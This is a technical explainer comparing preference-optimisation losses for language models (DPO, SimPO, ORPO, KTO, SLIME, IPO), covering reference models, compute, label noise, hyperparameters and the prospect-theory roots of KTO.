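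If both are baselines, one can blend them. Zhao and colleagues used α times the length-normalised γ_ref plus (1 − α) times γ. In the example, the reference model's averages are −0.80 and −0.95, so at β = 2 its baseline is 0.30. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the blend is 0.65. Blending raised the length-controlled win rate of length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but only from 61.4% to 61.9% with Llama-3-70B. Their separately tuned SimPO scored higher than the blend with GPT-4 Turbo (48.4%) but lower with Llama-3-70B (60.9%), so it remains unclear how much a reference model adds to a well-chosen constant.

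Liao and colleagues suggest one thing it could add. By Bayes' rule,

log π(y|x) = log π(x|y) + log π(y) − log π(x)

and the term log π(y) is high for stock phrases such as "That's a great question", which are likely after almost any prompt. A reference model rates such phrases about as highly as the policy does, so subtracting its log-probability removes most of the effect. Their own method, RMiPO, runs the policy without the prompt to estimate log π(y). It then calculates how much the prompt raises the probability of each response, and sets a smaller margin when the prompt helps the chosen response more than the rejected one. The correction is only partial, because the scores that RMiPO compares are still SimPO's and still contain log π(y).

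*InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) proves that the target policy of DPO-type objectives changes with the reference model, so it reflects the starting model as well as people's preferences. This dependence can look like a defect, but the KL penalty exists to produce it. Dropping the reference model from the loss does not entirely remove the dependence, since training still begins from some model's weights.

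### KTO without a reference model

KTO's pointwise loss needs more care, because it has no second response to cancel a constant baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a version that assumes a uniform reference model. KTO's reference point is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. Under a uniform reference model the unknown constant appears both in that average and in the reward of the response being scored, so it drops out, leaving

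log π(y|x) + H

where H is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π over its own responses. (Ethayarajh and colleagues print a minus sign before H, but the subtraction gives a plus.) A response then counts as a gain if it is likelier than the policy's average response. If that average were −40, the chosen response in the example would score +2 and the rejected one −4. Length matters here as it does in CPO, because a long response can fall far below the average whatever its quality.

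They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback for one epoch, with λ_D and λ_U as the weights on desirable and undesirable responses and λ_U fixed at 1:

| | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, λ_D = 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 |

Removing the reference model from KTO lowered scores by six points on grade-school mathematics and one point on the reasoning tasks. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found the reference-free version more sensitive to the class weights, since moving λ_D to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered both scores by several points. Standard KTO is sensitive to them too, and its BBH score fell by 7 points when λ_D was raised from 1 to 1.33.

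### Memory and computation

For each pair, DPO runs both responses through the policy and through the reference model, which makes four forward passes. ORPO needs two and keeps no second model in memory. Hong and colleagues derive this halving from the formulas, not from timed runs, and it overstates the saving. Training also needs a backward pass through the policy for each response, which costs roughly as much as two forward passes. With the forward pass as the unit, the costs are:

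| Per two responses | Policy forward | Reference forward | Policy backward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| ORPO, CPO, SimPO | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| KTO | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

KTO takes more compute than DPO because it estimates its reference point from mismatched examples, in which each prompt is paired with another prompt's response. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe this as one additional forward pass, but the estimate needs the response's probability under both the policy and the reference model. Developers can skip the estimate by setting the reference point to zero, and KTO then takes the same compute as DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this reasonable when SFT on the same desirable responses comes first.

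By this count, dropping DPO's reference model should save about a quarter of the computation. Liao and colleagues measured almost exactly that on four 80 GB GPUs, where SimPO trained in 6.17 hours and DPO in nearly 8. RMiPO, which also evaluates the responses without their prompts, took 6.75 hours. Peak memory use was about 62% for SimPO and up to 82% for DPO. The 20-point difference is 16 GB per GPU, the size of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. The second model does not double memory use, because the model being trained also needs memory for gradients, optimizer state and intermediate results.

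DPO can also achieve most of this saving. The reference model and the dataset never change, so a developer can calculate the reference log-probabilities once, store two numbers per pair and remove the model from memory before training starts. For the roughly 60,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, the file would take about half a megabyte. Over three epochs, DPO's computation per pair falls from 24 units to 20, against 18 for a reference-free loss. With a single epoch, precomputing saves only memory. It doesn't work if the policy generates new responses during training, and for KTO the mismatched examples must also be chosen in advance.

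Adapter training also avoids keeping a second copy of the model in memory. The developer freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, so switching the adapter off recovers the starting model. The reference passes are still needed. If SFT also used an adapter, the developer has to merge it into the main weights first, or switching off would recover the pretrained model rather than the SFT model.

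ORPO also removes the separate SFT stage, but that stage takes little compute. One epoch of SFT on the chosen responses takes 3 units per pair, so SFT followed by three epochs of DPO takes 27, the same as four and a half epochs of ORPO. Hong and colleagues ran ORPO for up to ten epochs.

### What can go wrong without an anchor

SimPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two averages. If both fell by 1, to −1.76 and −2.10, the loss would stay at 0.866, but the typical token probability of the chosen response would drop from 0.47 to 0.17. The same likelihood displacement can occur in DPO, because the reference model restrains how far the probabilities of the two responses move apart but does not stop them from falling together. The SFT terms in ORPO and CPO penalise a fall in both.

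KTO scores each desirable response on its own, so a fall in that response's probability raises the loss unless the reference point also falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable responses still both decline when the learning rate is too high.

Length drift affects DPO more than SimPO. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, answers after three epochs averaged 2,284 characters for a tuned DPO model and 1,843 for SimPO. Adding only length normalisation to their baseline DPO model, while keeping the reference model, shortened its answers from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. DPO sums implicit reward over all tokens, so a longer response has more tokens from which to gain reward, and the reference model does not correct for this.

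A reference model's usefulness also depends on the text it favours. When Ethayarajh and colleagues applied DPO directly to pretrained models, without SFT, the responses became much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent entire conversations. KTO kept the average length roughly constant when starting from the same pretrained models, so the choice of reference model cannot fully explain DPO's results.

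The clearest reports of a reference-free method degrading a model come from Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*. They fine-tuned three small models on a third of UltraFeedback, then ran preference training with adapters on the rest:

| | MT-Bench: SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME | Arena-Hard: SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
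| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

On Arena-Hard, SimPO left Qwen3 with a lower score than SFT alone and reduced Gemma's score to nearly zero, while DPO improved all three models. Afanasyev and Iov attribute this to "unlearning", their name for likelihood displacement, but they infer it from the benchmark scores rather than from log-probabilities. Poorly chosen hyperparameters could also explain SimPO's results, because Afanasyev and Iov set γ to 0.2 for every model. Liao and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their settings.

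### SLIME

The loss that Afanasyev and Iov propose as a remedy, Stabilized Likelihood Implicit Margin Enforcement (SLIME), has no reference model and three terms. With their default settings, and Δ for the difference between the two average log-probabilities, it is

L_SLIME = −0.1 · log P(y_w|x) + 0.1 · average of [softplus(−log π(t) − 1.25)]^2.5 + max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5(Δ − 1))

where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) and the average runs over the tokens t of the rejected response.

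The first term is SFT on the chosen response, with a small weight. The middle term keeps the rejected response from becoming too unlikely, on the reasoning that much of it is fluent or partly correct text the model should not forget. This term is small for likely tokens and grows steeply for unlikely ones. A token with a probability of 0.33 contributes 0.03 before averaging, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 2.1. The last term pushes the two responses apart and is exactly zero once Δ reaches 1.5, so the push stops there, whereas SimPO's push only weakens.

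In the running example, if every rejected token has the same probability, Δ is 0.34 and the three terms are 0.076, 0.030 and 0.973, which add up to 1.08. If both averages fell by 1 per token, the total would rise to 1.31, but SimPO's and DPO's losses would not change.

SLIME had the highest MT-Bench score on all three models. But on Arena-Hard, which separates models better, DPO scored higher on Llama, and SLIME's small leads on Qwen and Gemma were within the error ranges. Afanasyev and Iov also removed parts of the loss one at a time on Gemma. Removing the SFT term lowered the MT-Bench score most, from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the protection for rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74. The smaller drop may be noise, since changing the exponent from 2.5 to 2.0 gave 5.76, below the 5.86 at 1.5. The evidence for an explicit SFT anchor is therefore stronger than the evidence for the rest of the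 design, which adds several hyperparameters and has no published test above 4 billion parameters.

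## How KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses labeled good or bad, whereas ORPO, CPO, SimPO and SLIME all compare a chosen response with a rejected one. The label can be a user's thumbs-up or the outcome of an automatic check. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, builds on KTO to learn from the results of running code.

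Developers can also use KTO on preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into two examples, marking the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. They call this assumption naive, and a response can be good even if another was preferred to it. But splitting the pairs lets them train KTO and DPO on the same data, and lets us reuse the running example.

### Building the loss

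KTO uses the same implicit reward as DPO, written r below. In the running example, r is +2 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one. DPO subtracts the second from the first, while KTO subtracts the reference point, z0, from each. The exact z0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so a response's reward exceeds z0 if its log-probability has risen more than that of the policy's typical response.

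KTO then multiplies the difference by β and passes it through the logistic function σ, which gives a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the reference point. Prospect theory, the economic theory behind KTO's name, uses a different curve to describe how people value gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it because its exponent makes training numerically unstable.

The label sets the sign. The value of a desirable response goes up as r rises, and the value of an undesirable one goes up as r falls:

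v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(β(r − z0)) for a desirable response

v(x, y) = λ_U · σ(β(z0 − r)) for an undesirable response

The class weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, and developers change them mainly when one kind of label is rarer than the other. The loss for one example is

L_KTO = λ − v(x, y)

where λ is the weight of the example's class. Training averages this over the dataset. The constant λ only keeps the loss from going negative and has no effect on what the policy learns.

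Other accounts use different notation, in some cases without affecting training. Winata and colleagues put β inside both the reward and the reference point, and the documentation for Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* multiplies the class weight by 1 − σ. But *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that can't be KTO's loss, because its sign depends on whether r is above z0 instead of on the label. Under that formula, a desirable response below the reference point would gain value by dropping further.

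### The running example under KTO

Suppose z0 is 1 and β is 0.1, with both class weights at 1.

| | Chosen, marked desirable | Rejected, marked undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward r | +2 | −6 |
| r − z0 | +1 | −7 |
| Input to σ | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Value | 0.525 | 0.668 |
| KTO loss | 0.475 | 0.332 |

Before training, the two implicit rewards and z0 were all zero, so each example started with a loss of 0.5. The chosen response's loss has barely fallen, because its reward is only 1 above the reference point. Most of the reduction in loss comes from the rejected response, as it did under DPO.

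KTO's total loss also rises slightly under the likelihood displacement that left DPO's loss unchanged, where the implicit rewards were −3 and −11. With z0 still at 1, the loss on the chosen response rises from 0.475 to 0.599 and the loss on the rejected one falls from 0.332 to 0.231, so the sum rises from 0.807 to 0.830. Lowering the reference point could not cancel this penalty, because a KL divergence cannot be negative and the sum would still be 0.824 at z0 = 0.

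### The gradient

During training KTO treats z0 as a constant, so the gradient for one example is

∇L_KTO = ∓ λ · β · s(1 − s) · ∇log π(y|x), with s = σ(β(r − z0))

The sign is minus for a desirable response, which training makes more likely, and plus for an undesirable one, which training makes less likely. In the running example, the factor β · s(1 − s) is 0.0249 for the chosen response and 0.0222 for the rejected one, compared with 0.031 for both in DPO.

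The product s(1 − s) peaks at 0.25 when s = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as s approaches 0 or 1. KTO therefore pushes hardest on responses near the reference point and hardly at all on responses far from it in either direction. DPO's factor, β · σ(−m), shrinks only when the pair is already in the right order. The table compares the two at β = 0.1. For KTO, the first column is how far a response is on the correct side of z0 (above it if desirable, below it if undesirable). For DPO, it is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

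| Lead in implicit reward | KTO factor | DPO factor |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.0007 | 0.0993 |
| −30 | 0.0045 | 0.0953 |
| −10 | 0.0197 | 0.0731 |
| 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| +10 | 0.0197 | 0.0269 |
| +30 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
| +50 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

The two losses behave almost identically on examples that the policy has already learned. On examples that it gets badly wrong, DPO weights the gradient at nearly its maximum of 0.1, while KTO's weight is close to zero. In the revised version of their paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to KTO's gradient tends to zero as its reward tends to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of the log-probability stays bounded.

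KTO can also stop distinguishing between two responses whose implicit rewards have both changed a lot. Suppose training on similar text has raised the implicit reward of a chosen response to 40 and that of its rejected partner to 42. DPO uses only the difference of −2 and applies a factor of 0.055 to correct the order. With z0 = 1, KTO's factors are 0.0019 and 0.0016, so it barely updates the model on either response.

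Length affects how soon this happens, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If a desirable response loses 0.1 of log-probability per token relative to the reference model, its reward is −3 at 30 tokens and −30 at 300. With z0 = 0, KTO's factor is 0.0244 for the short response and 0.0045 for the long one, even though the policy has changed by the same amount per token. KTO's family of losses allows a normalising factor for each response, which could correct for this, but Ethayarajh and colleagues set it to 1.

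### Wrong labels and hard examples

KTO learns little from examples whose implicit reward strongly contradicts their label, which is useful when the label is wrong. If someone accidentally clicks thumbs-up on a poor answer, and the rest of the data has taught the policy to avoid such answers, the implicit reward of that answer will be very negative. DPO would push strongly to reverse what the policy had learned, while KTO would change it very little.

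KTO lacks this protection at the start of training. Every implicit reward is then zero, so a mislabelled response gets the same full factor of 0.025 as a correctly labelled one. KTO can discount a wrong label only after other examples have moved the response's implicit reward far enough in the direction opposite to the label.

A different property of the loss helps from the first step. For any one response, the losses under the two possible labels are 1 − s and s, which always add up to 1 when the class weights are equal. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that losses with a constant sum of this kind are robust to flipped labels when one trains a reward model on pairs. The proof doesn't cover KTO, but similar arithmetic works for single responses. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, the average loss on a response that deserves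 to be called desirable is

0.9 · (1 − s) + 0.1 · s = 0.1 + 0.8 · (1 − s)

On average, the gradient has the same direction as with perfect labels and 80% of the strength, so random mistakes only slow KTO down. Neither property of the loss helps with systematic mistakes, such as annotators regularly approving confident answers that are wrong, because nearly all the labels on those answers will agree with each other.

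KTO also can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a difficult example. Suppose annotators correctly mark most long technical answers in a dataset as undesirable and a few excellent ones as desirable. As the policy learns to avoid long technical answers, the implicit rewards of the excellent ones fall too, and KTO's updates to raise them get weaker as they fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit complex data for this reason, and they suggest lowering β and training for more epochs.

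A lower β lets KTO learn more from examples far from the reference point. KTO's factor falls to half its maximum at a distance of about 1.76/β from that point, which is 17.6 at β = 0.1 and 176 at β = 0.01. An example with a lead of −50 gets 3% of the maximum factor at β = 0.1 and 94% at β = 0.01. But a lower β raises the factor just as much for mislabelled examples, so a developer who lowers it to learn from hard examples gives up much of the protection against wrong labels.

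### Estimating the reference point

Calculating z0 exactly would require generating responses from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it from the microbatch, the group of examples that the hardware processes together. They pair each prompt with the next example's response, and the last prompt with the first response. They then average the log-ratio of policy to reference model over these mismatched pairs, replacing a negative average with zero because a KL divergence is never negative. The result serves as z0 for every example in the microbatch.

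For instance, if the mismatched log-ratios for four examples were 3, −1, 4 and −2, their average would be 1, so z0 would be 1. If they were 1, −3, 0 and −2, the average would be −1, but z0 would be 0 because it can't be negative.

KTO could skip a forward pass by leaving each response with its own prompt, but the rewards would be unrepresentative, because people often chose those responses as clear examples of good or bad answers and training pushes their rewards to extremes. The same text is less likely to have such an extreme reward after an unrelated prompt.

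KTO needs at least two examples per microbatch so that the shift can pair each prompt with another example's response. With only one example, the shift would pair the prompt with its own response, and z0 would equal that response's reward whenever the reward was positive. Then r − z0 would be zero, the loss would stay at 0.5, and the push on the response would never weaken.

The estimate is biased because the policy did not generate the mismatched responses and would rarely write them after those prompts. For example, if the policy learns to avoid a bad response whatever the prompt, the log-ratios fall and the estimate may be too low. Replacing negative averages with zero biases the estimate upward. If the true value is zero and two microbatches give +1 and −1, replacing the −1 with 0 raises their average from 0 to 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by pointing out that people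 also judge a response against whatever examples come easily to mind. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show that this bias is harmless.

Small microbatches make the estimate of the reference point, z0, noisier. If the mismatched log-ratios have a standard deviation of 6, their average has a standard error of 4.2 with two examples and 2.1 with eight. At β = 0.1, an error of 4.2 reduces the gradient from a response that is really at the reference point by only 4%. At β = 0.5, the same error reduces it by more than 60%, so large microbatches matter more when β is large. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step. Developers with little memory often add up gradients from several microbatches before each update, but this does not improve the estimate, because each microbatch still calculates its own z0. Hugging Face's implementation also requires a fixed order of examples,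 since it assigns the mismatched responses before training starts.

The definition of z0 varies between papers. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) defines it separately for each prompt, as Ethayarajh and colleagues do before they approximate it with one number per microbatch. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for making reasoning models more factual, defines it as an average over the whole dataset and estimates it with a moving average. A moving average is less noisy than an estimate from a single small microbatch, but it lags when the policy is changing quickly.

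### What the reference point does

Ethayarajh and colleagues give an intuition for the purpose of z0. If the model raises the reward of a desirable response in a blunt way that also raises the rewards of its other responses, z0 rises too and the loss does not improve. To improve the loss, the model has to learn what makes that particular response desirable.

In the running example, suppose an update raises the chosen response's implicit reward from 2 to 5 and z0 from 1 to 4. The loss stays at 0.475 and the gradient factor at 0.0249, so training keeps pushing the reward up as strongly as before. If z0 were fixed at zero, the loss would fall from 0.450 to 0.378, and the update would count as progress.

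The intuition is only partly right, because Ethayarajh and colleagues stop gradients from passing through z0 to make training more stable. As a result, z0 affects the size of each response's gradient but never its direction, and nothing in the gradient directly discourages a rise in the KL divergence. In RLHF, by contrast, the KL penalty itself pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

A higher z0 has the opposite effect on undesirable responses. If z0 rises from 1 to 4 while an undesirable response's reward stays at −6, its loss falls from 0.332 to 0.269 and its gradient factor from 0.0222 to 0.0197. The gradient on undesirable responses therefore shrinks sooner as the policy drifts.

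The size of these effects depends on how z0 compares with 1/β, which is 10 here. Changing z0 from 1 to 0 in the example barely alters the factors, which become 0.0248 and 0.0229. If z0 were 20, they would be 0.0122 and 0.0064, so KTO would weight the desirable response nearly twice as heavily as the undesirable one.

This also explains why developers can set z0 to zero after SFT on the same desirable responses. If the SFT model is the reference model, the policy has already learned most of what it can from those responses. KTO then mainly moves probability from undesirable responses to many others, so the KL divergence stays close to zero. Without that SFT stage, or with SFT on different data, Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it necessary to estimate z0. Hugging Face also offers APO-zero, a loss for unpaired data that needs no such estimate, and recommends it when the desirable responses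 are better than the model's default output.

### What happens when the design changes

To test these choices, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of the loss at a time. They started from Zephyr-SFT, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the UltraChat dialogue dataset, and trained each variant for one epoch on UltraFeedback. One variant fixed z0 at zero. Another replaced the loss 1 − σ with −log σ, the concave shape found in DPO, whose gradient does not vanish on badly misplaced examples. A third made the value function a straight line, so its gradient is constant. TydiQA, in the last column, tests question answering in multiple languages.

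| | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 36.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 31.2 |
| z0 fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 29.0 |
| Concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.6 |
| Linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 33.6 |

Fixing z0 at zero lowered every score slightly. The starting model had been through SFT on UltraChat rather than on UltraFeedback's desirable responses, and Ethayarajh and colleagues would advise estimating z0 in that case. But the four-point drop on GSM8K may be chance. Every GSM8K score in these experiments is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 questions. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

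The concave shape lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, which is harder to attribute to chance. We would expect this if the logistic shape helps because it ignores misplaced examples. But on TydiQA, the concave variant matched the SFT model's score while standard KTO fell five points below it, so the logistic shape isn't better for every skill.

The linear variant of KTO pushes every undesirable response down equally hard, however unlikely it already is, much like the unlikelihood training that failed for Rafailov and colleagues. The reference point z0 has no effect in this variant, because it changes only the size of the push, which is constant here. The linear model scored only 6.1 on BBH, but it still beat the SFT model on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2, so it could evidently write usable answers. BBH gives credit only for an exact match, so the model may have stopped giving its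 answers in the expected form.

Jung and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the concave shape is bad in itself. They treat the problem as binary classification, with the implicit reward times β as the score and the usual −log σ as the loss. They prove that the sum of this loss over a chosen and a rejected response is always greater than DPO's loss on the pair, so lowering the sum also lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. In the running example, with no reference point, the two losses are 0.598 and 0.437, which sum to 1.036, compared with 0.371 for DPO.

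To lower the ceiling, they subtract a reference point halfway between the average rewards of the desirable and undesirable responses. If the example pair were the whole dataset, the scaled rewards would be 0.2 and −0.6 and the midpoint −0.2, so each loss would be 0.513 and the sum 1.026. The improvement is larger when both rewards have fallen. At implicit rewards of −3 and −11, the sum is 1.142 without the midpoint and again 1.026 with it. Like DPO's loss, the shifted loss does not change when both rewards fall by the same amount, whereas KTO's reference point cannot fall below zero with the rewards.

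Adding the midpoint clearly raised GPT-4-judged win rates on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, for both a 1.6-billion-parameter model and Mistral 7B. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) says the resulting loss preserves informative gradients across samples. A concave loss can therefore work with a suitable reference point, but the ablation by Ethayarajh and colleagues shows that it does worse with KTO's reference point and without separate tuning. Their largest drops were on reasoning tasks that Jung and colleagues did not use in this comparison.

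### Choosing β

In KTO, β controls how quickly the value levels off on either side of the reference point. Much as in DPO, a policy under a large β stops learning from a response after a smaller change in its probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the same default as DPO, 0.1.

They recommend values between 0.01 and 0.1 if the model has already been through SFT on the same data, and between 0.1 and 0.5 if the starting model is already very capable. A capable model has less to gain from moving away from its starting point, so it makes sense to stop the push earlier. Their suggested settings for UltraFeedback follow this pattern:

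| Starting model | β |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, after SFT | 0.05 |
| Llama-3 8B, without SFT | 0.10 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, after further SFT | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 0.50 |

These are compromises between benchmarks. The last model in the table scored 16.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, against 13.0 for the same model with further SFT, but only 20.4 on BBH against 32.4. In the experiments with Zephyr-SFT, too, no value of β was best at everything:

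| β | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 33.2 |
| 0.1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 | 32.7 |

HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs. The only large difference is the drop on GSM8K at β = 0.5. At that setting, a response gets less than half the maximum push once its reward is about 3.5 from the reference point. Correct solutions that are hard for the model to produce could easily be that far below it.

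### Choosing the learning rate

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects KTO's results more than any other setting. They advise using 2 to 10 times the rate that works best for DPO. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the default rate for DPO is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and they start KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with AdamW, a standard optimizer.

They attribute the difference to the size of the sigmoid's input. DPO uses the gap between two responses, while KTO uses the distance of one response from the reference point, which tends to be much smaller. In the running example, the gap is 8 and the distances are 1 and 7. KTO's gradient factor is also half of DPO's at the start of training (0.025 against 0.05), but AdamW divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, so a constant factor of two should make little difference by itself.

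Hugging Face is more cautious. Its default learning rate is 10⁻⁶, and it warns against exceeding that for most models at β = 0.1. It also recommends lowering the rate along with β, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 5 × 10⁻⁶ for every model they list, including Llama-3 at β = 0.05. Both sources accept rates up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ in some cases, so it is sensible to start near 10⁻⁶ and increase the rate while watching the average implicit reward of the desirable responses. If that average falls along with the average for undesirable responses, the rate is too high. A flat average is not a concern after SFT, because the reference model already writes desirable responses well, which leaves little room for improvement.

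For most of their own experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues instead used DPO's default learning rate for every method, with an older optimizer called RMSProp, to keep the comparison close to the original DPO experiments. They say that rate is usually too low for KTO, so KTO might have scored higher with tuning. The variants in the ablation may also have had different best rates, which could explain part of the gap between them.

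## What each objective assumes about human preferences

Each preference loss assumes something about how the people giving feedback judge responses. DPO assumes that they compare two responses and tend to pick the one with the higher score. KTO assumes that they look at one response and feel it as a gain or a loss. Hong and colleagues did not derive ORPO from a theory of preference, but its formula implies one.

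### One score for each response

In the running example, DPO's loss implied a 69% chance that a person would prefer the chosen response. The Bradley-Terry model behind that figure gives each response a single score and treats disagreement as random variation. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability as an average over people, each of whom prefers one response or the other. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a tactful one, Bradley-Terry scores the blunt answer 0.41 higher, though perhaps nobody has such a slight preference.

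Raheja and Pochhi describe two ways real preferences violate the model's assumptions. First, people's choices can form a cycle. For instance, they may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity. If 60% of people held each preference, the best-fitting scores would all be equal, and the model would predict an even split for every pair. Second, annotators differ from one another. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify which types of annotator are present; doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

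ORPO makes the same assumption about choice with a different score. Write a for the odds of the chosen response and b for the odds of the rejected one. Then

σ(log a − log b) = a / (a + b)

The left side is the Bradley-Terry formula with log odds as the score, and its negative logarithm is ORPO's preference term. The implied chance that a person prefers the chosen response is therefore that response's odds divided by the sum of both responses' odds. In the running example, this is 0.879 / (0.879 + 0.499), or 64%. Raheja and Pochhi list the odds ratio as a separate preference model, but it is the Bradley-Terry model with a new score.

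DPO's score measures how far training has moved a response's log-probability from the reference model's, so before training it implies a 50% chance that people prefer the chosen response in any pair. ORPO's score depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to a response's tokens. At the reference model's log-probabilities, it already implies a 56% chance for the chosen response. As a claim about people, this would mean that they prefer text the model rates as more probable. Nobody has proposed this, and stock phrases contradict it because they are probable but not preferred. Training makes the assumption more accurate by changing the model so that it assigns higher probabilities to the responses people chose. But ORPO has no derivation like DPO's that connects its score to a hidden reward.

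### When everyone agrees

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object mainly to how Bradley-Terry handles pairs on which raters agree. If everyone prefers A to B, Bradley-Terry can fit a probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in score. The best policy then never produces B, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect on the pair.

Small samples are often unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. Many datasets record only one judgment per pair, which always looks unanimous. Ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward model underfits and so never assigns infinite scores. DPO has no reward model and so lacks this accidental protection, though developers can still stop training early.

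Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log odds of the preference probability, which RLHF and DPO implicitly maximise when Bradley-Terry holds. On that scale, raising the share of people who prefer a response from 99% to 99.6% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability itself. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with a different reward: the probability that people prefer a response to one drawn from the reference model. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always has an effect. The reward also doesn't require a single scale of quality, so IPO can handle preferences that form cycles, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out.

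For one pair, the loss is

L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

where h is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. In the running example h is 8 and the target at β = 0.1 is 5, so IPO would narrow the gap, while DPO would keep widening it.

A fixed target can rank the two responses in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the loss to show that the policy's gap in log-probability should equal the reference model's gap plus the margin. In the example, the reference model's gap is −2, so the policy's target is 3. If the reference model's gap were −8, the target would be −3, and a policy with zero loss would still be more likely to write the rejected response.

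Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO against DPO only on simple examples with a few possible actions, so their argument is mostly mathematical. The same reasoning applies to ORPO, whose preference term also keeps falling as the odds ratio grows. KTO's value function is bounded like IPO's reward, but it has no target either, so its gradient shrinks but never reverses direction.

### Prospect theory

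KTO starts from a theory of decisions under risk that Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed in *Prospect theory* to replace expected utility theory. In expected utility theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Kahneman and Tversky described choices that break this rule. For example, people give too little weight to outcomes that are merely probable compared with certain ones, which makes them cautious when offered a sure gain and willing to gamble to escape a sure loss.

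Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and measured its curves. Over three one-hour sessions each, 25 graduate students chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. Tversky and Kahneman calculated each gamble's cash value to a student as the midpoint between the lowest sure amount the student accepted and the highest the student refused.

People in this theory judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, not by their total wealth. They have diminishing sensitivity, so each further dollar matters less the further the outcome already is from that point. They also show loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The value function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted combines these:

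v(z) = (z − z0)^α for a gain

v(z) = −λ · (z0 − z)^α for a loss

The median student had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With the reference point at zero, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. Winning $200 has a value of 105.9, slightly less than twice the value of winning $100. The raw choices show the same loss aversion, as the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

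The other half of the theory is a weighting function, which replaces the stated probabilities with the weights people act on. People overweight small chances and underweight large ones. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, but valued a 95% chance at only $78.

These are medians of noisy answers. When students valued the same gamble again in another session, the correlation between their two answers averaged 0.55.

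KTO uses the value function but leaves out the weighting function. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that people never see a language model's full probability distribution, so they cannot distort it.

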